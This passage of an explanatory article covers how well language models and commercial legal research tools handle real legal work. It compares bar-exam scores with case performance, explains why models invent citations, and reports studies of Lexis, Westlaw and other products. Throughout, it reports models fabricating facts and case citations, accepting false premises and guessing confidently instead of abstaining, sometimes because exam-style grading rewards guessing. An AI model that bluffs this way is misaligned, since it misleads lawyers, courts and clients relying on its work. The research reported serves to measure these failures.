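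It is not clear how much of the overall correlation has to do with law. American exam questions predicted performance on Chinese cases about as well as Chinese exam questions did, with correlations of 0.820 and 0.788, which suggests that the exams partly measure general ability. But there is some evidence that legal questions also measure something more. In a smaller set of 14 model groups, removing Llama 3.1 8B changed the correlation between case scores and C-Eval, a general test in Chinese, from 0.81 to −0.52, while the correlation for the Chinese legal exam fell only from 0.83 to 0.62. However, the C-Eval scores did not always come from exactly the same model versions. Contamination could also have affected the exam scores, and the researchers did not test for it.

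### How the models went wrong on real cases

The models were weakest at choosing the right law. They averaged 66.9 for citation relevance, 72.6 for argument validity and 79.3 for constraint extraction, and they scored lower on citation relevance than on argument validity in all seven areas of law. Two practising lawyers who marked a sample of the answers also gave lower average marks for citations than for arguments, but the sample covered only ten prompts and the difference in their combined marks was not statistically significant.

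Han and colleagues identified five recurring types of failure:

- citing law that is irrelevant, outdated or too broad for the point;
- leaving out a legal condition, such as fault, causation or the burden of proof;
- adding facts or evidence that the prompt did not contain;
- arguing for the wrong side, or switching sides midway;
- jumping from a general rule to a conclusion without connecting it to the facts.

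One prompt concerned a medical negligence dispute in which the court had refused to order a second expert appraisal. Qwen3 235B cited relevant law and argued fairly well that the court was right. But it wrote that the first appraisers had reviewed all the outpatient records and electrocardiograms, which the prompt did not mention. The response received full marks for citation relevance, three out of four for its argument and one out of four for constraint extraction. In a court filing, those invented details would be false statements of fact, and a lawyer who checked only the citations could miss them. A multiple-choice exam gives a model little opportunity to make this kind of mistake, because the model only has to pick an answer.

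LegalScope's case tasks still differ from legal practice. The researchers summarized the facts, so no model had to read a long file or reconcile conflicting documents. All the cases are Chinese, and results might differ in a system that relies more heavily on earlier court decisions.

### Why a strong correlation does not give an error rate

Even a strong correlation only helps to rank models. LegalScope's case scores do not give an error rate either, or the share of answers a lawyer could safely use, because their level depends heavily on the marking scheme. When the researchers marked the same 200 answers with three versions of the scheme, the average was 76.8 under the first, 56.3 under a stricter one and 71.3 under the final one. They reasonably judged the strict version too harsh, partly because a lawyer's marks for the same answers averaged 75.5.

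The average of 66.9 for citation relevance does not mean that a third of the citations were wrong, because an answer could lose marks for citing a real source that was too general as well as for citing a made-up one. The grader also did no legal research of its own, so it could not reliably tell whether an unfamiliar authority existed. Even if exam scores correlated perfectly with these case scores, they would not show a law firm how often a model fabricates citations, which is the figure it most needs.

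### The Polish exam and a human pass mark

The exam that Karp and colleagues studied has a pass mark set for people, which LegalScope lacks. Besides the knowledge test, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. They need 50 points out of 100 and must not make a fundamental error. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments by the same standards.

| Model | Knowledge test | Written judgment |
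|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70 | 8 |

Claude's score of 40 on the knowledge test is misleading because it ran out of time after 30 of the 50 questions and got 20 of those right. Bielik, a small Polish model, came within four points of GPT-4.1 on the knowledge test but wrote a far worse judgment. All three models failed the written part, even though they could search a collection of legislation commentary and earlier rulings while human candidates had to rely on memory.

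The committee gave every model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. It found irrelevant and non-existent provisions in the judgments, and each model got the make-up of the deciding panel wrong. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that the facts did not raise. One committee member warned that its writing "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an automatic examiner, gave each of the three judgments between 85 and 90 points.

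This is a small study of models from 2025, with one judgment per model, and stronger models have since appeared. The committee also knew it was marking AI work. Its members said this had not influenced them because the judgments were so much worse than those of human candidates, but only blind marking could settle that. The search system's design may also have contributed to the failures, since it often retrieved rulings that did not fit the case.

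Even so, the results show how uneven a single model's legal ability can be. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 identified procedural details such as filing dates, fees and deadlines with about 98% accuracy. A person who could do that reliably and score 74% on the knowledge test would probably not cite a provision that does not exist.

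## Why models that pass the exam still invent cases

Bar exams test some of the most repeated statements in the law. Textbooks, course notes and court opinions all set out the elements of negligence, for example, so a language model's training data contains them many times, in many wordings. A citation to a particular case may appear in only a few documents, and a model can't work out the page on which the case begins through legal reasoning. A model can therefore learn the law tested on a bar exam well and still be unreliable about individual cases.

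### How a model writes a citation

American case citations follow a rigid format. For example, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023) gives the parties, volume number, series of law reports, first page, court and year. Training text contains huge numbers of these citations, so models almost always get the format right.

Citation details are less reliable. *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668 (1984), appears so often that 668 is by far the most probable continuation of "*Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S." For an obscure case, hundreds of page numbers may be about equally probable, but the model will usually write one anyway because the court opinions it imitates don't leave the page number blank.

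Each piece of the citation then shapes the next. Once a model has written an invented party name, it continues with a court, a year and a holding that suit that name. Some of the pieces may be real even though the whole is false. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. A case does begin on that page of that volume, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

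### Why rarely cited cases are harder

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors statistically. It starts from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and compares writing true statements with recognising them. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones. A model can take this test without further training if we accept every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues proved that

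error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny for page numbers, because a case has one correct first page and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model cannot tell true citations from false ones at all, it gets half the test wrong, and by the formula nearly every citation it writes will be false.

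"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. The minimum should be roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, for example, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all.

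Page numbers are arbitrary in this sense, and many trial court decisions are rarely cited later. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial publishers created the official page numbers, so public collections of opinions sometimes lack them. A model's training data may therefore include an opinion but not its proper citation.

None of this makes fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Their result applies to models immediately after pretraining, and later training could in principle teach a model to abstain.

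### What Dahl and colleagues found in 2024

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of legal hallucinations. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The 14 tasks ranged from confirming that a case exists to stating its central holding.

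For nine of the tasks, the researchers checked the answers against legal databases. No database held the answers to the other five, so the researchers asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's output, and looked for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but a model can also make the same mistake twice, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

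On the questions with reference answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Some later accounts, including *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), give the range as 58–82%, but the paper itself reports 88%. The study counted any factually wrong answer, such as the wrong judge's name, as a hallucination, so 58% is not the share of citations that GPT-4 would have invented in a brief. It is still a high rate for a later version of the model that had passed the bar exam. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed with each other, GPT-4 was wrong about 45% of the time, little better than guessing.

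When results from all tasks and models were combined, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for district courts, where trials take place. GPT-4's results on individual tasks, with a few worked examples in the prompt, follow this pattern less consistently. The table shows the share of its answers that were hallucinations.

| Task | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
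|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court that decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Give the case's citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Name the judge who wrote the opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |

The first row exaggerates the difference between courts because the question included the citation, and only Supreme Court cases appear in *U.S. Reports*. On the other five tasks that covered all three levels, GPT-4's average hallucination rate fell from 67% for the Supreme Court to 58% for district courts. Refusals may have contributed to this drop, since Dahl and colleagues did not count them as hallucinations, although they report that refusals were generally rare.

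Comparisons among Supreme Court cases give better evidence that obscurity matters. Three of the four models made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth of the Court's decisions, measured by how central each was in the citation network. Models also did worst on the oldest and newest cases. When they misidentified an opinion's author, they tended to name one of a few justices. Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean.

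The researchers then asked questions with false premises, such as requests for details of a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, or for the year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it never overruled. GPT-4's answers accepted the false dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and the false overruling in 53%. PaLM 2's answers accepted almost every false premise, while Llama 2's accepted almost none, but often for the wrong reason, since they frequently denied that the case or the judge existed. People without legal training are especially likely to ask such questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most worrying result, and probably the most likely one, is an answer built on the user's mistake.

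The models' confidence did not reliably indicate whether their answers were correct. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, for example, it is right 80% of the time. Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence by asking the same question ten more times and counting how often the answer stayed the same. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

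### Whether newer models invent fewer cases

Williams warns that studies of legal AI errors use methods too different for their results to be compared. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page.

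By that definition, about 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Fabrication is much less common than it was in 2023, but it has not declined steadily. The later rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), although comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of the earlier models makes it look larger. These figures leave out misgrounded citations, so the total error rate would be higher.

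Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. These changes make checking harder, but they cannot by themselves explain GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and still had the lowest rates.

Models did much worse on a harder test. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, gave 21 models legal questions based on 1,000 recent American opinions and asked them to list the authorities the court had cited. The models could not search. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. Size and legal training helped little. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 3.8 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 1.5, while SaulLM-54B, a model specialised in law, scored 3.8.

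When models did badly on this and two similar tasks, they nearly always gave a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty. They did so in more than 94% of low-scoring answers for 20 of the models and 89% for GPT-5 mini. These percentages don't measure how many citations were invented, because a real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it. The prompt also required models to list authorities directly. The test shows that models rarely abstain when they cannot reproduce a court's list.

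Programmers have a similar problem with models that invent names for packages, which are bundles of reusable code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they produced did not exist. The best rate had not improved since a 2024 study, in which the best model had a rate of 3.59%.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Products that search a legal database are a separate matter because they don't have to rely on memory. But given the trend so far, law firms have no good reason to assume that the next model will stop inventing cases.

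### Why guessing pays on an exam

Later training could teach models to abstain more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading them discourages it. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong, as the MBE does, rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Nine of the ten influential AI benchmarks they examined graded answers this way and gave no credit for "I don't know".

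Human candidates guess on exams too, but they learn outside exams that bluffing can be embarrassing or harmful. Developers mostly judge models by exam-like tests, where a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

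p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, an error costs 1 point, and answering pays whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. With t = 0.99, an error costs 99 points, and the model should abstain unless it is more than 99% sure. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula makes it 3.)

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score, p = 60% | Expected score, p = 95% | Expected score, p = 99.5% |
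|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary exam) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −39 | −4 | 0.50 |

An answer with a 95% chance of being right is therefore well worth giving on a bar exam but not under the strictest rule. Such penalties are not new. India's engineering and medical entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when none of the usual options in a legal multiple-choice question is right. The questions came from CaseHOLD, in which a model reads an excerpt from an American court opinion and picks which of five holdings the court attributed to a cited case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

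Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of six generative models, answered 88.2% of the original questions correctly. When the right holding was missing, it still picked one of the others 37.8% of the time, and the other five models did so 61.6% to 85.6% of the time. A high score on questions that always include the right answer is poor evidence that a model will avoid citing a case when none supports the point. These were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings. Since all the holdings were real, the errors would amount to citing real cases for points they don't support, rather than inventing cases.

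A useful model has to abstain on the right questions, which takes good calibration and not just greater caution. Demir also tested Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the right holding was missing, Jev picked a wrong one only 30.1% of the time, but it abstained on 26.2% of the questions that contained the right answer, compared with 4.2% for Gemini. Across all the questions, the two chose a wrong holding about equally often (18% for Jev and 19% for Gemini), because Jev made more mistakes when the right one was available.

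The right threshold for legal work depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. Demir knew of no estimate of this, and the answer will differ between a rough internal memo and an appeal brief. A lawyer who must look up every case anyway might accept a fairly low threshold, while someone with no access to a legal database would need a very high one.

### Objections to this explanation

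The scoring argument shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but not how much fabrication results. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from an experiment in which they told three small models not to guess if unsure of a citation. The share of low-scoring answers that still gave a specific authority fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. The share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three. Telling a model not to guess can apparently prevent some guessing, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare their citations.

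Some confident errors may occur because an outdated rule is common in the training data, rather than because the current rule is rare. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence out of ten. ChatGPT gave 4 wrong answers with a confidence of at least nine, Perplexity gave 9 and Meta AI gave 19. The systems did worst on ten problems that tested a 2018 change in the law, getting between 50% and 70% right. John, Singh and Panachakel suspect that decades of older judgments outweighed the new statute in the training data. However, ten problems is a small sample, and the prompt demanded a definite verdict, which may have inflated the confidence ratings.

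*Innovation* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts a statement as a fact simply because it belongs to the body of text the training data came from. By that standard, a sound but original legal argument would be a hallucination, while a fake case that appeared in the training text would not. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by separating valid statements from errors at the outset. But it then assumes that the training data contain no errors, which is unrealistic for the law, since the published opinion in *Mata* discusses invented cases. The paper's response is that mistakes in the data would only raise error rates.

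A legal answer can be partly right. A case may support half of a sentence, or be good law in one state but not in another. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories, right, wrong and "I don't know", are incomplete and that a long answer can contain several errors of different seriousness. They add that a search system does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing convincing. Their account works best for questions with a single answer, such as whether a case exists and where to find it, and these are the questions that matter most for fabricated citations.

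### How small error rates add up

A model that rarely gets a citation wrong can still produce many faulty briefs, because a brief usually cites many cases. If each of 20 citations has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 18% of such briefs (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain at least one false citation. With 40 citations, about 33% would. A model that cites more cases per brief therefore needs a lower error rate per citation to keep the risk the same.

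The next table applies this calculation to the rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Share of citations that are false | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5, approximate) | 99.7% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 74% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o version) | 22% |
| 0.05% (hypothetical) | 1% |

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model asked about an obscure point may invent several cases in one brief and none in the next. Clustering reduces the number of faulty briefs but puts more false citations in each. If every brief's citations were either all right or all false, an error rate of 1% per citation would affect only 1% of briefs. At that error rate, the true share of faulty briefs is probably between 1% and 18%.

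GPT-4 got about 49 of the 200 MBE questions wrong and still beat the average first-time candidate on that part of the bar exam, but a court filing has no such margin for error. To keep the chance of at least one wrong citation in a 20-citation brief down to 1%, a model would have to get 99.95% of its citations right, or all but one in 2,000, assuming errors are independent.

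## How accurate legal research tools are

A legal research tool retrieves real legal sources for the model to read before it writes, which should remove the need to guess at citations. Vendors sold the first such tools on that promise. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which employed two of the GPT-4 bar exam paper's authors, wrote that its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* and ran the first preregistered test of them. They found that retrieving sources first reduces errors, but that the tools they tested still gave many false or badly supported answers.

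### From the question to the linked answer

Vendors publish few details, but retrieval-augmented generation generally starts with a search based on the lawyer's question. Often the system converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and looks for passages with similar embeddings. It then gives the question and the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer, and the product adds links to the sources.

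In a trial before the main study, the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, about the standard courts use to review abortion restrictions. The search found *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But *Reynolds* describes the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The model presented that standard as current law and cited *Reynolds*. A lawyer who clicked the link would have seen a positive symbol beside the case.

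Legal research tools can go wrong from the start by searching for the wrong issue. A practice bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have worked out before searching.

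A search by similarity can also confuse unrelated terms that sound alike. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude". It also attributed a real Virginia case to a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The researchers suspect that the search matched his name to the word "judge" and to the plaintiff, William Luther.

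Even a passage on the right subject may not be the law that applies. A Texas decision can match a question about Ohio almost word for word without binding an Ohio court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists jurisdiction, date, forum and procedural posture among the factors that determine whether a source supports a legal claim. Textual similarity is a poor guide to these factors. For example, Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

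The model can also misread a good source. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. The article it cited described the federal ban on possession but explained that the Fifth Circuit had struck it down. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, after the test. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. It also cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held.

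Links help a lawyer check an answer, but they are sometimes missing where they are most needed. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which would leave the false statement in place without a citation.

### How Magesh and colleagues tested the tools

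The researchers wrote or collected 202 open-ended questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They later reworded a few questions, but leaving those out changed the tools' hallucination rates by no more than about two percentage points.

The researchers put each question to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they asked a version of GPT-4 that could not search. They told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless necessary, which may have raised its error rate.

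People with legal expertise marked every answer by hand and put it in one of three groups:

- An accurate answer was correct, and its citations supported its main points.
- A hallucinated answer contained a false statement or cited a source for something it did not support.
- An incomplete answer was a refusal, irrelevant, or correct but without the citations it needed.

This marking counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement, even one that did not matter to the question. But a partial answer counted as accurate if everything in it was true and supported. To check the marking, another reviewer graded 48 answers without seeing the first marks and agreed on 85% of them.

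The percentages below come from the published counts. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without search | 49% | 43% | 8% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI clearly performed best. Ask Practical Law AI had an equally low hallucination rate, but mainly because it so often failed to give a full answer. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall, but its full answers were about as likely as GPT-4's to contain a hallucination. With only 202 questions, the hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI could be off by about five percentage points in either direction by chance.

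Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. If every word carried the same risk, a tool with Lexis+ AI's error rate per word would hallucinate in about 26% of 350-word answers (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). Length could therefore explain roughly half of the difference between the two tools' hallucination rates.

### Where searching helped

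The next table shows the share of answers with a hallucination for each type of question.

| Question type | Number | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 43% | 20% | 34% | 14% |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | 49% | 19% | 41% | 26% |
| False premise | 22 | 9% | 18% | 23% | 5% |
| Facts about a case | 30 | 57% | 3% | 17% | 13% |

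The tools' advantage over GPT-4 was largest on questions about a fact about a case, such as its author, year or citation. Models recall these arbitrary details poorly. But the tools often gave no complete answer to such questions, so part of the advantage came from abstaining. The advantage was much smaller on questions about what the law is, which make up more of a lawyer's research.

A research tool can do worse than the model alone on easy questions. On twenty questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, GPT-4 hallucinated on one, Lexis+ AI on none and Westlaw's tool on nine.

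Another 20 questions came from practice bar exams, with the answer choices removed. GPT-4 and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on nine, Westlaw's tool on seven and Lexis+ AI on six. GPT-4 had earlier picked the right choice in about three quarters of MBE questions. The two results come from different questions and different versions of the model, but they are compatible because an explanation can reach the right conclusion and still contain a false statement or a bad citation, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't penalize.

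The researchers also compared the retrieved documents with the answers to work out why the tools hallucinated. Poor searching contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Lexis+ AI therefore seemed to need better search above all, while Westlaw's tool often found useful material but misread it. These causes are partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received.

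### The dispute over the Westlaw results

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles written by Thomson Reuters lawyers. It did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promoted the finding that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

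Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Its *AI on Trial* explained that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its library, including many of those in the study. The objection was fair, since the tool should refuse such questions. But Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters replied that it had provided access in the days before publication, after seeing a draft. Magesh and colleagues say they got access after the first release.

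The researchers tested the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May and added the results. It was accurate twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded for Thomson Reuters that internal tests had found about 90% accuracy on questions like those customers ask. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions the company rarely or never saw.

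The published counts give little support to this explanation. The least typical questions are probably those with false premises and those asking for facts about a case. Excluding them raises the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. The tool also did badly on the basic rule questions, which are not unusual. Different marking standards may explain more of the gap, but Thomson Reuters did not include its questions or grades in the reply, so outsiders could not check this.

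The two sides also used "hallucination" differently. Before the study, Dahn had said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but was talking about invented cases and statutes. Jeffrey Pfeifer, chief product officer at LexisNexis's legal business, told LawSites that the company's promise covered linked citations, and that a missing link was a sign to users that the system could not validate the citation. Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real sources, so these narrower claims may have been largely true. But they are much less useful to a lawyer than "hallucination-free" suggests. The researchers pointed out that a tool would meet the LexisNexis standard if it linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer.

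The study asked deliberately difficult questions, so its error rates do not show how often lawyers met errors in ordinary use. The rates are also out of date, so neither 17% nor 33% can be taken as the error rate of a product on sale today. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the study tested the product. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

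### Vals AI's comparisons with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published two studies of legal products in 2025. The first, in February, covered seven tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The tasks were extracting data from documents, answering questions about them, summarising them, marking up changes to a draft, analysing transcripts, building chronologies and researching company filings in EDGAR, a US government database. Vals AI tested Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver, and graded their responses automatically against reference answers. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from these tasks.

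Most of these tasks, like the MPT, test how well the system uses material it is given, not whether it can find the governing law. Vals AI had planned to include legal research but moved it to a second study.

Large law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers for Vals AI's *VLAIR* study, published in October 2025. Vals AI tested three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, as well as ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions. They had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing who or what had written it.

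Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited authorities 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. All the AI products also beat the lawyers on accuracy alone. The three specialised products scored between 78% and 81% on accuracy, with an average of 80%, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. On the quality of authorities, the specialised products averaged six points more than ChatGPT.

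LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products did better overall, but the lawyers had fewer zeros, which graders gave for missing or substantively wrong answers, and beat the AI products on four of the ten question types. One question asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised that it was about securities and scored 100%, while some AI products thought it was about real estate.

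The lawyers lost marks partly because their answers were brief. They scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations, because they cited a weak case and did not explain the exceptions. The AI products gave longer answers and scored between 80% and 100%. A client might well have wanted the exceptions, but the lawyers might have supplied them if the study had let them ask follow-up questions.

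Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 75% of questions and trailed them by an average of 9 points on the rest. Those figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, far more than the 5 to 9 points in the main results. Vals AI must have calculated the two sets of figures in different ways, so it is better not to rely on the 31-point margin.

The products scored 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, although ChatGPT's score did not fall. Everyone had difficulty with the one question that required a survey of all 50 states. The other questions were easier than real research in one respect, because they told the products where to look, for example in California primary law, which reduced the risk of finding a rule from the wrong place.

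The products also rarely abstained. They reported being unable to find the right sources in only 18 of about 800 answers. Eight of these came from ChatGPT, which often went on to answer from memory.

All the market leaders were absent from Vals AI's legal research benchmark results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Companies are more likely to withdraw poor results than good ones, so the published scores may make the industry's tools look better than they are. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was a customer.

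### Evidence on newer Westlaw and Lexis products

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested tools that survey the law of all 50 states, including tools from both market leaders. The vendors advertise these tools as saving days or weeks of work. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with a survey that government lawyers had compiled over more than six months.

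| Tool | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Some of the same researchers had helped develop STARA, a research system, so they had an interest in its success. STARA adds definitions and cross-references to each section of a statute before a model classifies the section as relevant or irrelevant.

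The two commercial tools made opposite mistakes on a question about whether states could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Lexis+ AI missed an Alabama statute that allows the deduction. Westlaw's tool incorrectly reported that Alaska has such a statute and cited unrelated provisions. A lawyer can catch an error like Westlaw's by reading the cited provisions, but has to repeat the search to find a state that Lexis+ AI left out.

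Both overall scores are poor. The published error counts imply that about 40% of the correct answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 60% of the time. But the answer key was incomplete. For example, the government lawyers had missed self-employment programmes or statutes in five states. STARA's measured accuracy rose to 92% after Afane and colleagues corrected such gaps. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so those tools' true scores may also be higher. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

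The results are weak evidence of how these companies' products handle an ordinary question about one state's law, because unemployment insurance is a narrow field and a 50-state survey is among the hardest research tasks.

Court cases show what can happen when such errors end up in court filings. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with two briefs drafted with Westlaw's CoCounsel. John Farris was appealing a longer sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. An employee of his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

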